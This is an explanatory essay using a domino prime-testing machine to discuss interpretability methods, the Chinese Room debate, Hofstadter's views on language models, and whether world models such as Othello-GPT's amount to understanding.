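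The researchers then found such translations in practice. One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out whether the person giving the mango was named first or second, and then picks the other person. They included models with random weights, which had received no training and couldn't do the task. With a flexible translation, interventions on these models still gave the result that the algorithm predicted 100% of the time.

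A second experiment used a small network whose task is to decide whether two pairs of items are alike in that both pairs match or neither does. With random weights and the most flexible translation, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers tested their translations on examples they hadn't used to fit them, so this accuracy didn't come simply from memorizing the answers.

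For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, the predictions stayed at about 50% however flexible the translation was. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their translations still weren't powerful enough. They also described the perfect translation in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

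### Telling a good explanation from a bad one

The usual remedy is to allow only simple translations. With the domino computer, one could require each step of the algorithm to match the position of a single loop. The step "Does 7 divide the number?" would meet this requirement, but "Which place does it have in the list of primes?" would not. Researchers who study networks usually require linear translations, which can only add up the activities of different units in fixed proportions. When Sutter and colleagues used linear translations on the largest Pythia model they tested, the match became nearly perfect only once the model had finished training. This is much closer to what one would expect of a method that detects what a network has learned.

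But allowing only linear translations assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. If so, researchers who make this assumption will miss part of the algorithm. Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them combine unrelated features of a network to imitate a step of the proposed algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The stricter translations in the study failed to find meaningful features in harder tasks, so the paper recommends using the more flexible ones and checking carefully for such imitations.

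It also helps to ask where each step happens. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under interventions even if this doesn't show which part of the network represents which step. The claim about the list of primes has this weakness, because testing it means moving the signals in all nine loops at once. The claim that the 7-loop tests for divisibility by 7 is more specific, and one can test it by moving a single signal.

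Ayonrinde and Jaburi tried to say what an explanation should achieve, and distinguished two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. "The machine looks the number up in a list of primes" is behaviourally faithful to the nine-loop machine for every input from 2 to 840, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it gets the steps wrong.

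Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be about the network itself and not any software around it, refer to things that really exist rather than fictions, trace causes to effects without gaps, and be possible to prove wrong. Hofstadter's answer, "Because 641 is prime", fails at least the third condition, since it leaves out the whole mechanism. The answer that no loop was finishing a lap at the right moment meets the conditions much better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless base their view of explanation on *The Beginning of Infinity*, the book in which Deutsch defended Hofstadter's answer.

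These conditions describe the goal well, but to check whether an explanation's steps match a network's activity, somebody still has to decide how to translate one into the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, though they admit that the best one for a particular person depends on what that person already knows, wants to do and considers precise enough. The ideal explanation may well be unique, but the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers often can't identify it with their current tests.

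Testing new numbers can narrow the choice between explanations. Someone who studied the domino computer only up to 840 might not know whether it uses nine loops or a list of primes. At 841, the divisor stretch should fall if the machine uses a list and stand if it uses the loops, and it stands. Jonas and Kording mention a more practical test, which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed in 2002 when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. To make the machine get 841 right, a person who believes it uses loops will add one with 29 dominoes, while a person who believes it uses a list will look for a misprint.

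All of this assumes that people can understand the right explanation once they have found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism, and they think that mechanistic interpretability depends on it. They offer no argument that it is true, and they worry about "alien concepts", ideas that a network uses and that no human could understand. A concept that is only unfamiliar is a smaller obstacle. An observer who had never heard of prime numbers could still notice that the divisor stretch falls when a loop finishes a lap just as the input signal arrives. From there they could work out which numbers always leave it standing, and so discover the primes below 841 for themselves.

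## Does the domino computer itself understand prime numbers?

The domino computer almost certainly doesn't understand prime numbers. Someone watching the nine-loop machine might discover the primes, but the machine could run for years without discovering anything. One row falls for 641, which is prime, and another for 637, which is not, but the difference has no further effect.

It is harder to say what the domino computer lacks. Hofstadter joked that the philosopher John Searle should like it. Searle used machines built from ridiculous materials, such as beer cans, to argue that no computer understands anything just by running a program. Hofstadter thought a machine of any material could understand if it had the right organization. Even so, they would probably have agreed that the domino computer does not understand prime numbers.

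### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who are asked whether he ate it say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could do the same because they stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories too. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

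To test the strong view, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and some questions. They also give him rules, in English, for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to send back. He doesn't know that these replies are answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

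His English and Chinese answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, not even in the partial way that he understood German.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow conclusion, the only one that matters for the dominoes, is that programming a computer may make it seem to understand language but can't make it really understand. The broad conclusion is that human minds aren't computers.

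Searle's argument uses odd materials because a program can run on anything that can go through its steps. If running the right program were enough for understanding, a machine built from junk could understand Chinese. Searle cited Joseph Weizenbaum's description of a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and added water pipes and wind machines. (The beer cans came two years later, in his review of a book by Hofstadter and Dennett for The New York Review of Books.) Dominoes would fit easily on this list. He called such things "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as thoughts are. He thought brains have it because of their biology, just as leaves can photosynthesize because of theirs.

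### Does the whole room understand?

One common reply, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Similarly, the domino machine tests for primes even though no single domino does.

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that he leaves the room, having memorized all the rules and symbols, and does every step in his head. The entire system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. The only evidence that a separate part of him understands it is that the answers are good, and Searle was disputing whether good answers are enough. He also thought the reply would make far too many things count as understanding. A stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so a person who accepts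 the systems reply may have to admit that stomachs understand things.

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981) and followed it with a commentary defending the systems reply. They complained that Searle had begun with Schank's program, which could answer a few kinds of question, and then quietly switched to one that could pass for a native speaker. The second program might fill billions of pages, more than anyone could memorize, and they thought that readers who remembered its size would see that nearly all the understanding must be in the pages rather than in the man. Their commentary misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper", and he accused them of making up the quotation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted the mistake but denied that it was deliberate.

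Hofstadter and Dennett had a better argument, which started from an example by the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, so a tiny, extremely fast demon does it for them by tickling each neuron at the right moment. She goes on talking as before. Searle agreed that she still understands what she says, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need some help. He judged this system by the woman, even though the demon needn't understand a word, whereas he had judged the Chinese Room by the man who did the work. Hofstadter and Dennett then imagined her brain enlarged to the size of the Earth, with a human-sized demon working at a human pace, and asked whether Searle would now listen to the woman or the demon.

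Searle could reply that the woman has real neurons and the room has only paper. That is consistent, but it relies on his view of brains, and the man's ignorance was supposed to settle the matter without that view. So the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system understands nothing. The systems reply identifies the whole system as the place to look for understanding, but it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

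Hofstadter and Dennett didn't think every system understands. They denied that stomachs have minds, because one could find thoughts in a stomach only by inventing a code afterwards to fit the thoughts one wanted to find. One could find a Chopin concerto in the bubbles of a fizzy drink the same way. In their view, a mind needs a sophisticated system of representations that keeps itself up to date.

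### Materials and right answers

Hofstadter rejects the argument that the domino computer can't understand primes because it is only dominoes. He and Dennett wrote that if thinking machines ever exist, their powers will come "from their design and the programs that run in them", whatever they are made of.

Searle didn't rely entirely on materials either. He allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and said that only evidence could settle it. In his argument, the man in the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese even though he has a human brain. Searle ruled out toilet paper and stones because he was confident that they lack the causal powers of a brain, but he never said exactly what these powers are, so nobody can yet check whether dominoes have them.

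A system can compute a function correctly without understanding what the function is about. The full trial-division machine never makes a mistake, but it understands primes no better than the nine-loop machine, which gets 841 wrong. That error therefore doesn't explain why the nine-loop machine lacks understanding.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the dominoes. Suppose a clerk has nine rings of squares painted on the floor, with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 squares, and a counter on each ring. Whenever a bell rings, she moves every counter forward one square. When a light comes on, she raises a red flag if any counter is back at its starting square, unless it has just finished its first lap. Otherwise she raises a green flag. The light comes on after 641 bells, and she raises the green flag. She has carried out the nine-loop machine's algorithm without being told that it has anything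 to do with primes.

The clerk has the right kind of brain by anyone's standards, so materials can't be the problem. Hofstadter couldn't easily say that the whole system of clerk, rings and counters understands primes, because it has the same design as the dominoes. Even if the nine loops were built from living neurons, it would be strange to say that the tissue knows number theory. People can accept this whether or not they think brains are special.

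The domino example leaves open whether anything a computer does could amount to understanding. Searle argued for the stronger conclusion that nothing it does could. He said his adding machine could calculate but had no thoughts about numbers. He also pointed out that a fire simulated on a computer won't burn the neighbourhood down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he asked why anyone would expect simulated understanding to be real.

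But arithmetic isn't like rain, because someone who simulates the domino computer on a laptop really does find out whether 641 is prime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a version of weak AI on which computers only seem to calculate, just as they only seem to think, but this is hard to believe about testing for primes. In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter similarly sees no sense in saying that a robot vehicle that drives itself two hundred miles across a desert is merely simulating driving. Searle thought understanding was like rain, while Hofstadter thought it was more like arithmetic or driving. We can't use the domino computer to decide who was right, because it doesn't even seem to understand.

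People now have the same argument about language models. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes disagreement over whether these models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and over whether passing would show that they think. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (2025), James Somers asks how convincing an illusion of understanding has to be before we stop calling it an illusion. The trial-division machine is never wrong about primes, yet it creates no such illusion, so language models must impress people with something besides correct answers.

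### What could one add to the machine?

A person who knows what a prime is can see at once that 641 × 643 isn't one, because it is the product of two smaller numbers. The nine-loop machine would need an input row of 412,163 dominoes to test it, and would wrongly indicate a prime. The divisor stretch would still be standing at the end of the run because the machine has no loop of 641 or 643. The machine can only repeat its procedure, so it can't use the concept of a prime as the person does.

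A builder could reduce this gap by making the machine lay a new loop for each prime it found. With loops for the other 137 primes up to 840, it would be right about every input up to 727,608, and it could use those results to build more loops. This machine would do something with primes besides sorting them. It would still be odd to say that it understood them, since it could only use them to find more primes, but the claim would be less obviously wrong than it is for the original machine.

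The nine-loop machine doesn't represent its own method, which understanding may require. Nothing in it records that it has nine loops. Engraving its wiring diagram on a brass plate would add that record but wouldn't affect any domino. To be useful, the diagram would have to guide the machine, for example by helping it work out that its method fails at 841 and that it needs a loop of 29. This seems too much to demand in general, since people recognize faces with no idea how they do it. Self-reference may also be less important than Hofstadter believed. In Physics World, Deutsch objected that some mathematical statements refer to themselves without being conscious, and that most of his own conscious thought isn't about him.

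The builder could easily make the machine explain itself, after a fashion, with a card reading "Because the number is prime" that pops up when the prime stretch falls. Anyone who then asked why the divisor stretch was standing would get Hofstadter's preferred answer from the machine itself. The same card would pop up for 841, and it would be false. Hofstadter and Dennett give the example of the recorded voice that used to tell callers the time, which spoke good English but had no mind behind it. They would have been more impressed by a system that could handle follow-up questions, and they thought people would find out whether a machine had a mind by talking to it and listening carefully. Searle's room can answer every follow-up question, so this test would never have satisfied him.

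A machine that understood primes might also notice when something had gone wrong. If the exit row from its 7-loop jams, the nine-loop machine labels 49 as prime and gives no sign of a fault. A builder could add a second, unjammed copy and have a bell ring whenever the two give different answers, as they would for 49. But both copies would label 841 as prime. To catch that mistake, the machine would have to compare its answer with what a prime is, and running the same method again can't do that.

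Many people feel that the man in the Chinese Room fails to understand because he can't connect the symbols with anything in the world, such as hamburgers. Some of Searle's critics therefore suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that he could also work inside the robot. Some of his symbols would come from the camera and others would move the limbs, but he wouldn't know that, and he would understand no more than before.

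The domino computer has about as direct a connection with numbers as a machine could have, but it still doesn't understand them. When an ordinary computer prints "4", the mark stands for four only because people use it that way. In the domino computer, 641 dominoes in a row are 641 things whether or not anybody counts them, and the loop that tests for 7 has seven dominoes in it. Only the meaning of the two output stretches depends on people. Yet a child who has learned to count can go from seven dominoes to seven sheep, while the machine can't unless somebody sets up a domino for each sheep.

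### Hofstadter's symbols

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter gives his own account of what a mind needs. He uses the word "symbol" for a structure in the brain that becomes active when a person thinks of a particular thing, such as the Eiffel Tower or a penguin, not for a written mark like those in Searle's room. He says a video camera receives an image but doesn't perceive anything, because perceiving means narrowing a huge number of signals down until they activate a few symbols. For example, millions of tiny reactions in the nose of a traveller in an airport might activate the symbols for "sweet" and "smell", or for "gooey" and "fattening".

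By this description, the prime stretch looks rather like a symbol. Thousands of topplings lead to one event, and for inputs up to 840 that event happens exactly when the number is prime. But a person's penguin symbol can also become active when no penguin is present, because she is thinking of penguins. The prime stretch has no such use. If someone pushes it over by hand, the machine gives an answer without doing the test, and it hasn't started thinking about primes.

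The prime stretch also can't combine with anything to form a new concept. Hofstadter thought that human concepts differ from those of other animals because people can build new ones out of old ones without limit. From "mother", "father" and "either/or" they can form "parent", then "grandmother" and later "family". "Grocery store checkout stand" draws on dozens of concepts, including queues, candy bars, tabloids and credit cards. In the same way, a person can build "prime" out of "whole number" and "divide", and then form "twin primes", pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 641 and 643. A person who knows what a prime is can learn this concept from one sentence, but the domino computer would need somebody to lay more rows before it could use it.

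This is probably the best account of what the machine lacks, since it explains why adding a card or a bell helps so little. Each addition lets the machine do one more thing, and somebody else has to think of the next one. But it isn't an exact test. Hofstadter believed that minds come in degrees. He credited dogs with a fair number of symbols, guessed that mosquitoes have none, and compared a mosquito's inner life to that of a flush toilet. The domino computer presumably belongs at the low end of this scale. He didn't say how many concepts a system needs, or how freely it must combine them, before it understands something. Researchers have since proposed more precise definitions for trained networks.

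### What Hofstadter has said about language models

For years Hofstadter said that computer programs that handled language had no concepts at all. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an essay for The Atlantic in January 2018, he gave Google Translate a description of a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The French word for "his" or "her" depends on the thing owned, not the owner, and the program translated both cars as "sa voiture". A human translator would have noticed that this lost the distinction between the two cars and found another way to express it. Hofstadter thought the program bypassed the need to understand language and lacked even the idea that words stand for things.

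In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. He and a friend had asked it nonsense questions. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. A 2023 forum post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, later quoted this conclusion alongside his newer views.

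This was weak evidence even then. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong the same month, reported that GPT-3 could pick out his nonsense questions when its instructions included a warning that some questions might be nonsense. A wrong answer may show that a system lacks a concept, or only that nothing prompted the system to use it. GPT-3 is also long out of date, so its mistakes provide little evidence about current models.

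Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In an interview posted on 29 June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he compared GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, with a drugstore's automated phone line that says "Gotcha." He had no sense of an "I" behind the phone line, but he felt that there was "something more there" with the more advanced systems, and he wondered when they would deserve to count as at least partial selves. They still made too many mistakes for him to call them more intelligent than people, but he expected that to change in perhaps five years or perhaps twenty, not the hundreds he had once predicted. He found the prospect terrifying and said he thought about it practically every day. The change may have been less sudden than it looked, since the writer who posted the transcript reported that he had been saying similar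 things in private since at least 2014.

Hofstadter's theory of the self was about loops, so he was completely surprised that deep thinking could come out of the networks behind language models, in which signals travel only from input to output. Commenters on the transcript pointed out that a language model does have a loop of a kind, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

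Hofstadter's own dominoes might also have made him less surprised. The machine would do the same calculation if its nine loops were unrolled into straight rows. This shows that a long calculation doesn't need loops if there are enough parts, though it doesn't show that a one-way network can think.

In July 2023, Hofstadter wrote in The Atlantic about a text he disliked, in which GPT-4 explained in his name why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* quotes him as "baffled by the allure" of letting such systems do people's intellectual work. He thought it a deep mistake to treat them as reliable authorities about the world when they had never experienced anything in it except text. This is compatible with what he had said in the interview, because a person can suspect that there is somebody behind the words and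 still not trust them.

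## Does predicting every domino amount to understanding the machine?

A system can predict every domino correctly without understanding the machine. It could know that the divisor stretch will stay standing for 641, 643 and 647 without noticing that these numbers have anything in common. Gupta and Pruthi used the domino computer to argue that a world model isn't enough for understanding, though many AI researchers connect the two. Their example shows that keeping track of dominoes isn't enough, but a world model can represent more than which dominoes are standing, so the example doesn't rule out every world model.

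### Why researchers look for world models

The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions there before risking them. According to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, this is how people know, without trying it, that they shouldn't step in front of a moving train.

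Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. Gupta and Pruthi adopted what they took to be the prevailing meaning, an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. *World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the model only needs to copy the aspects of the world that are useful for prediction and control. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), separates researchers who want world models mainly for understanding the present situation from those who want them mainly for predicting the future. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a video generator might produce convincing footage of falling dominoes while losing track of any that are out of view.

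Gupta and Pruthi quote several researchers who link world models to understanding. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2022 that the ability to learn world models may explain why people and animals learn and understand far better than machines do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in 2025 that "understanding" is ill-defined but that mental world models seem key to human understanding. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, went further in 2023, saying he thought large language models build complex enough models of the world that "to some extent, they do understand the world".

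Of these three, only Ng infers understanding from having a world model. LeCun and Mitchell treat world models as necessary for understanding, which doesn't imply that they are sufficient. A reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's paper doubted that the researchers it cited considered world models sufficient, and asked for quotations. The quotations, which appear in an appendix to the published version, partly support the reviewer's doubt.

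### A network that was never shown the board

Ng's main evidence was Othello-GPT, a network built like a language model but trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board, and the trapped discs then change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

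Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They gave it neither the rules nor any information about the board, such as which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have done this by memorizing games, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

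*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to playing Othello at home while a bird outside calls out legal moves. You go out and find two kinds of seed arranged in a grid that matches your board. Li and colleagues looked for such a grid in Othello-GPT by training a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's activity. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when they used it on an untrained network.

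They then tested whether Othello-GPT used this information. They altered its activity until the probe reported a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained 0.12 mistakes per position on average, while the original predictions would have contained 2.68. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

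Linear probes, the simplest kind, failed in this first study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues had asked whether each disc was black or white, but the network recorded whether it belonged to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so getting from ownership to colour is an exclusive-or problem, which a linear probe can't solve. When Nanda and colleagues asked about "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear probes were right about more than 99% of squares. (Gupta and Pruthi credit the linear result to the first study.)

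A probe can also find a representation of the board that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer version encodes the board, but that only deeper versions use it to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, even the full-sized network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Simpler clues may be enough when few squares are empty.

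The network also seems to work out the board piece by piece. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one unit that activates when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This unit deals with one small part of the board, whereas a person would learn one rule about trapping discs and apply it everywhere. Singh and colleagues could describe 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer with short rules like this, but not the rest. Quanta Magazine calls such collections "bags of heuristics" and expresses doubt that they amount to a world model.

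Yuan and Søgaard (2025) were more favourable in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models represented the board in very similar ways. With the most training data, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, a much larger increase than one would expect from a person looking at a real board.

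So there is good evidence that Othello-GPT tracks a board and uses that information, even if its methods are untidy. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives Othello-GPT as an example of how a network can understand something. Gupta and Pruthi's argument applies even to a network that tracks its board perfectly.

### From one domino to the next

Their argument starts with the choice of states. Researchers who study a board game look for the contents of each square and ignore the grain of the wood. For the domino computer, the states are "standing" and "fallen". A world model that has these states and the rule for how one domino knocks over the next could predict the whole run for the input 641.

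If someone then asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls, the system can answer that the domino before it never falls, and can explain each earlier domino in the same local way, back to the first. But none of these answers includes the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that the system lacks what a person who understands the machine would know, and that "no amount of state tracking" could reveal it.

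Gupta and Pruthi allow that present or future AI systems may understand, perhaps by some means other than world models. They object only to treating a world model as proof of understanding. Searle went further and meant his Chinese Room to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

"No amount" is too strong, though, because a world model that includes the rules can also work out what would happen with other inputs. If the system ran every input from 2 to 840, it would track more than 3.5 million topplings and could list the 146 inputs that leave the divisor stretch standing. A person would soon recognize the list as the primes, but the system might not, because it can track every run without comparing them or looking for what those inputs have in common. State tracking can therefore supply all the evidence that the machine tests for primes, but drawing that conclusion takes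 something more than state tracking.

### Checking a proof

Gupta and Pruthi's second case comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step follows the rules. For some people it does, he wrote, but most also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. Until they know that, the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof, from 1990, that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. One such prime is 641, which is $25^2+4^2$. For 641, the proof concerns triples of positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2+4bc=641$. Zagier gives a rule for turning one triple into another, which depends on how large $a$ is:

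| Size of $a$ | New first number | New second number | New third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: $a+c$ is less than $b$ | $a+2c$ | $c$ | $b-a-c$ |
| Medium: anything in between | $2b-a$ | $b$ | $a+c-b$ |
| Large: $a$ is more than $2b$ | $a-2b$ | $a+c-b$ | $b$ |

If you apply the rule twice, you get back to where you started. For example, it turns (25, 2, 2) into (21, 25, 2), and (21, 25, 2) into (25, 2, 2). The only triple it leaves unchanged is (1, 1, 160). The others come in pairs, so the number of triples is odd (there are 93). A simpler rule just swaps $b$ and $c$. It also puts triples in pairs, and since 93 is odd, it must leave at least one unchanged. In that triple $b=c$, so $641=a^2+(2b)^2$, a sum of two squares.

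Anyone patient can check these steps, but it is much harder to see why somebody would think of the first rule. Gupta and Pruthi say that many mathematicians can easily verify the proof and still struggle to understand it. A world model of the proof, as they describe it, would track which statements follow from which. That would be enough to confirm that the first rule leaves exactly one triple unchanged, but not to identify this as the crucial step or explain the plan, which is to count the same triples in two ways.

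Mathematicians got a new example of this gap in July 2026, when an AI system helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space at each point. The conjecture said that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials can undo the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, recount that Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map for which this fails, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Computer checks in the proof language Lean appeared the same day, 20 July. Ramos and colleagues' check, in a different system, is dated 21 July.

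People knew almost at once that the conjecture was false, but making sense of the map took more work. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, appeared on 21 July. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but left open why those combinations have the coefficients they do. A reader can check every coefficient and still find the values arbitrary, like Poincaré's steps.

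Longer proofs may be harder to understand. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns of "odorless" proofs, which pass a formal check but give readers much less insight than they expect. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) considers a major result whose verified proof nobody understands well enough to explain. These examples support Poincaré's distinction for people and for proof-checking programs. They don't show whether the AI that found a result understood it, and finding a result clearly takes more than checking steps.

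### Picturing an atom

The third case is from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and that the atom gives off light when an electron jumps from an outer orbit to an inner one. A person could picture this atom and still wonder why anyone would propose it. Bohr wanted to explain why heated elements give off light only at sharp, separate frequencies. Hydrogen, for instance, produces a bright red line when its electrons jump from the third orbit to the second. Popper held that someone who has never heard of these lines can't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

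He was probably right, but understanding why Bohr proposed a theory is different from understanding atoms. A student could learn how the orbits produce the red line without learning what had puzzled physicists before 1913. The comparable question about the domino computer is why its builder chose nine loops, but Hofstadter's observer didn't ask that. Researchers who hope a network understands the physical world needn't claim it also understands the history of physics.

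### Could primality be one of the states?

An obvious objection to the domino argument is that Gupta and Pruthi chose the wrong states. A world model could represent that the input is prime, as well as the positions of the dominoes. They replied that this would make the world-model approach impossible to refute. Whenever a system failed to understand something, its defenders could add another state and say that the improved model understood. Gupta and Pruthi also thought that adding states this way was circular, because the understanding would come from whatever somebody had put into them.

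Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find almost any algorithm in almost any network if they allow themselves arbitrarily complicated translations between the two. A state labelled "prime" might also have very little effect on the computation, like the card that pops up when the prime stretch of dominoes falls.

But a defender doesn't always have to add abstract states afterwards to rescue a theory. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model built with limited computing resources. Tracking the run with 641 means following 6,410 topplings, whereas nine short divisions are enough to predict which stretch will fall. A system with little memory would do better to represent remainders than dominoes, even if its only aim were prediction.

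### What the reviewers said

Gupta and Pruthi submitted their paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, and Gupta's website has a copy of the reviews. Five of the six human reviewers scored it just below the threshold for acceptance and one scored it just above. Some mainly objected that the paper contained no experiments. Gupta and Pruthi answered that a philosophical argument doesn't need any, and cited the Chinese Room as a precedent.

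The most confident reviewer found the argument circular, arguing that Gupta and Pruthi had defined world models so narrowly that the models were bound to fail, and had then ruled out the obvious improvement. The reviewer asked why letting a world model represent primes would make it unfalsifiable. Gupta and Pruthi replied that a theory which allows any level of abstraction is too vague to test, so they had fixed the level to match earlier research. This explains why they chose standing and fallen dominoes, but it doesn't answer the question, because one could also fix the level at dominoes plus primality and test that.

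Several reviewers complained that the paper never defines understanding. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they had left it undefined on purpose, because philosophers don't agree on a definition and any definition would only move the problem to the words used in it. One reviewer responded that without a definition, a critic can always claim that an AI system lacks understanding, and nothing could prove the critic wrong.

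Gupta and Pruthi can defend their examples, because people don't need a definition to see that somebody who knows only which dominoes fell has missed something. But Gupta and Pruthi also draw a general conclusion about world models and human-level understanding, and the reviewer's objection to that conclusion is serious.

Another reviewer asked whether understanding has to take a form that people can read. For example, a network that learns to predict falling apples might hold Newton's law in its weights without being able to write down the formula. The rebuttal didn't address this question. The domino computer suggests that holding a rule isn't enough for understanding, since its layout embodies a test for divisibility and it understands nothing. But understanding doesn't require being able to state the rule either, since people can understand a language without being able to write its grammar.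 Experiments are needed to find out whether networks learn such laws.

A senior committee member at AAAI recommended rejecting Gupta and Pruthi's paper. The area chair, who noted that none of the reviewers were philosophers, wanted everyone at the conference to hear the argument and suggested a poster. AAAI accepted the paper as a poster, and it appeared in the proceedings in March 2026.

### Testing for primality

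The falsifiability reply is a good reason to restrict what counts as a state, but not to exclude primality. A claim about what a network represents can be wrong, as the Othello research shows. Li and colleagues first guessed that the network stored black and white in a simple linear form, and that guess failed. Nanda and colleagues guessed that it stored "mine" and "yours" that way instead, and their guess passed the same kind of test. Neither group could make its guess true by redefining the states.

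Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out conditions that make it harder for such claims to be trivially true. Researchers must be able to read the proposed state from the network's activity in a simple way. If they can read it just as simply from the input, the network hasn't learned it. If they can read it simply from the output, finding it inside is no surprise, because the network more or less had to represent it to do the task. To show that the state matters, researchers also have to change it and check whether the output changes as predicted. Good predictions alone don't show that a network has a world model. A program could play noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

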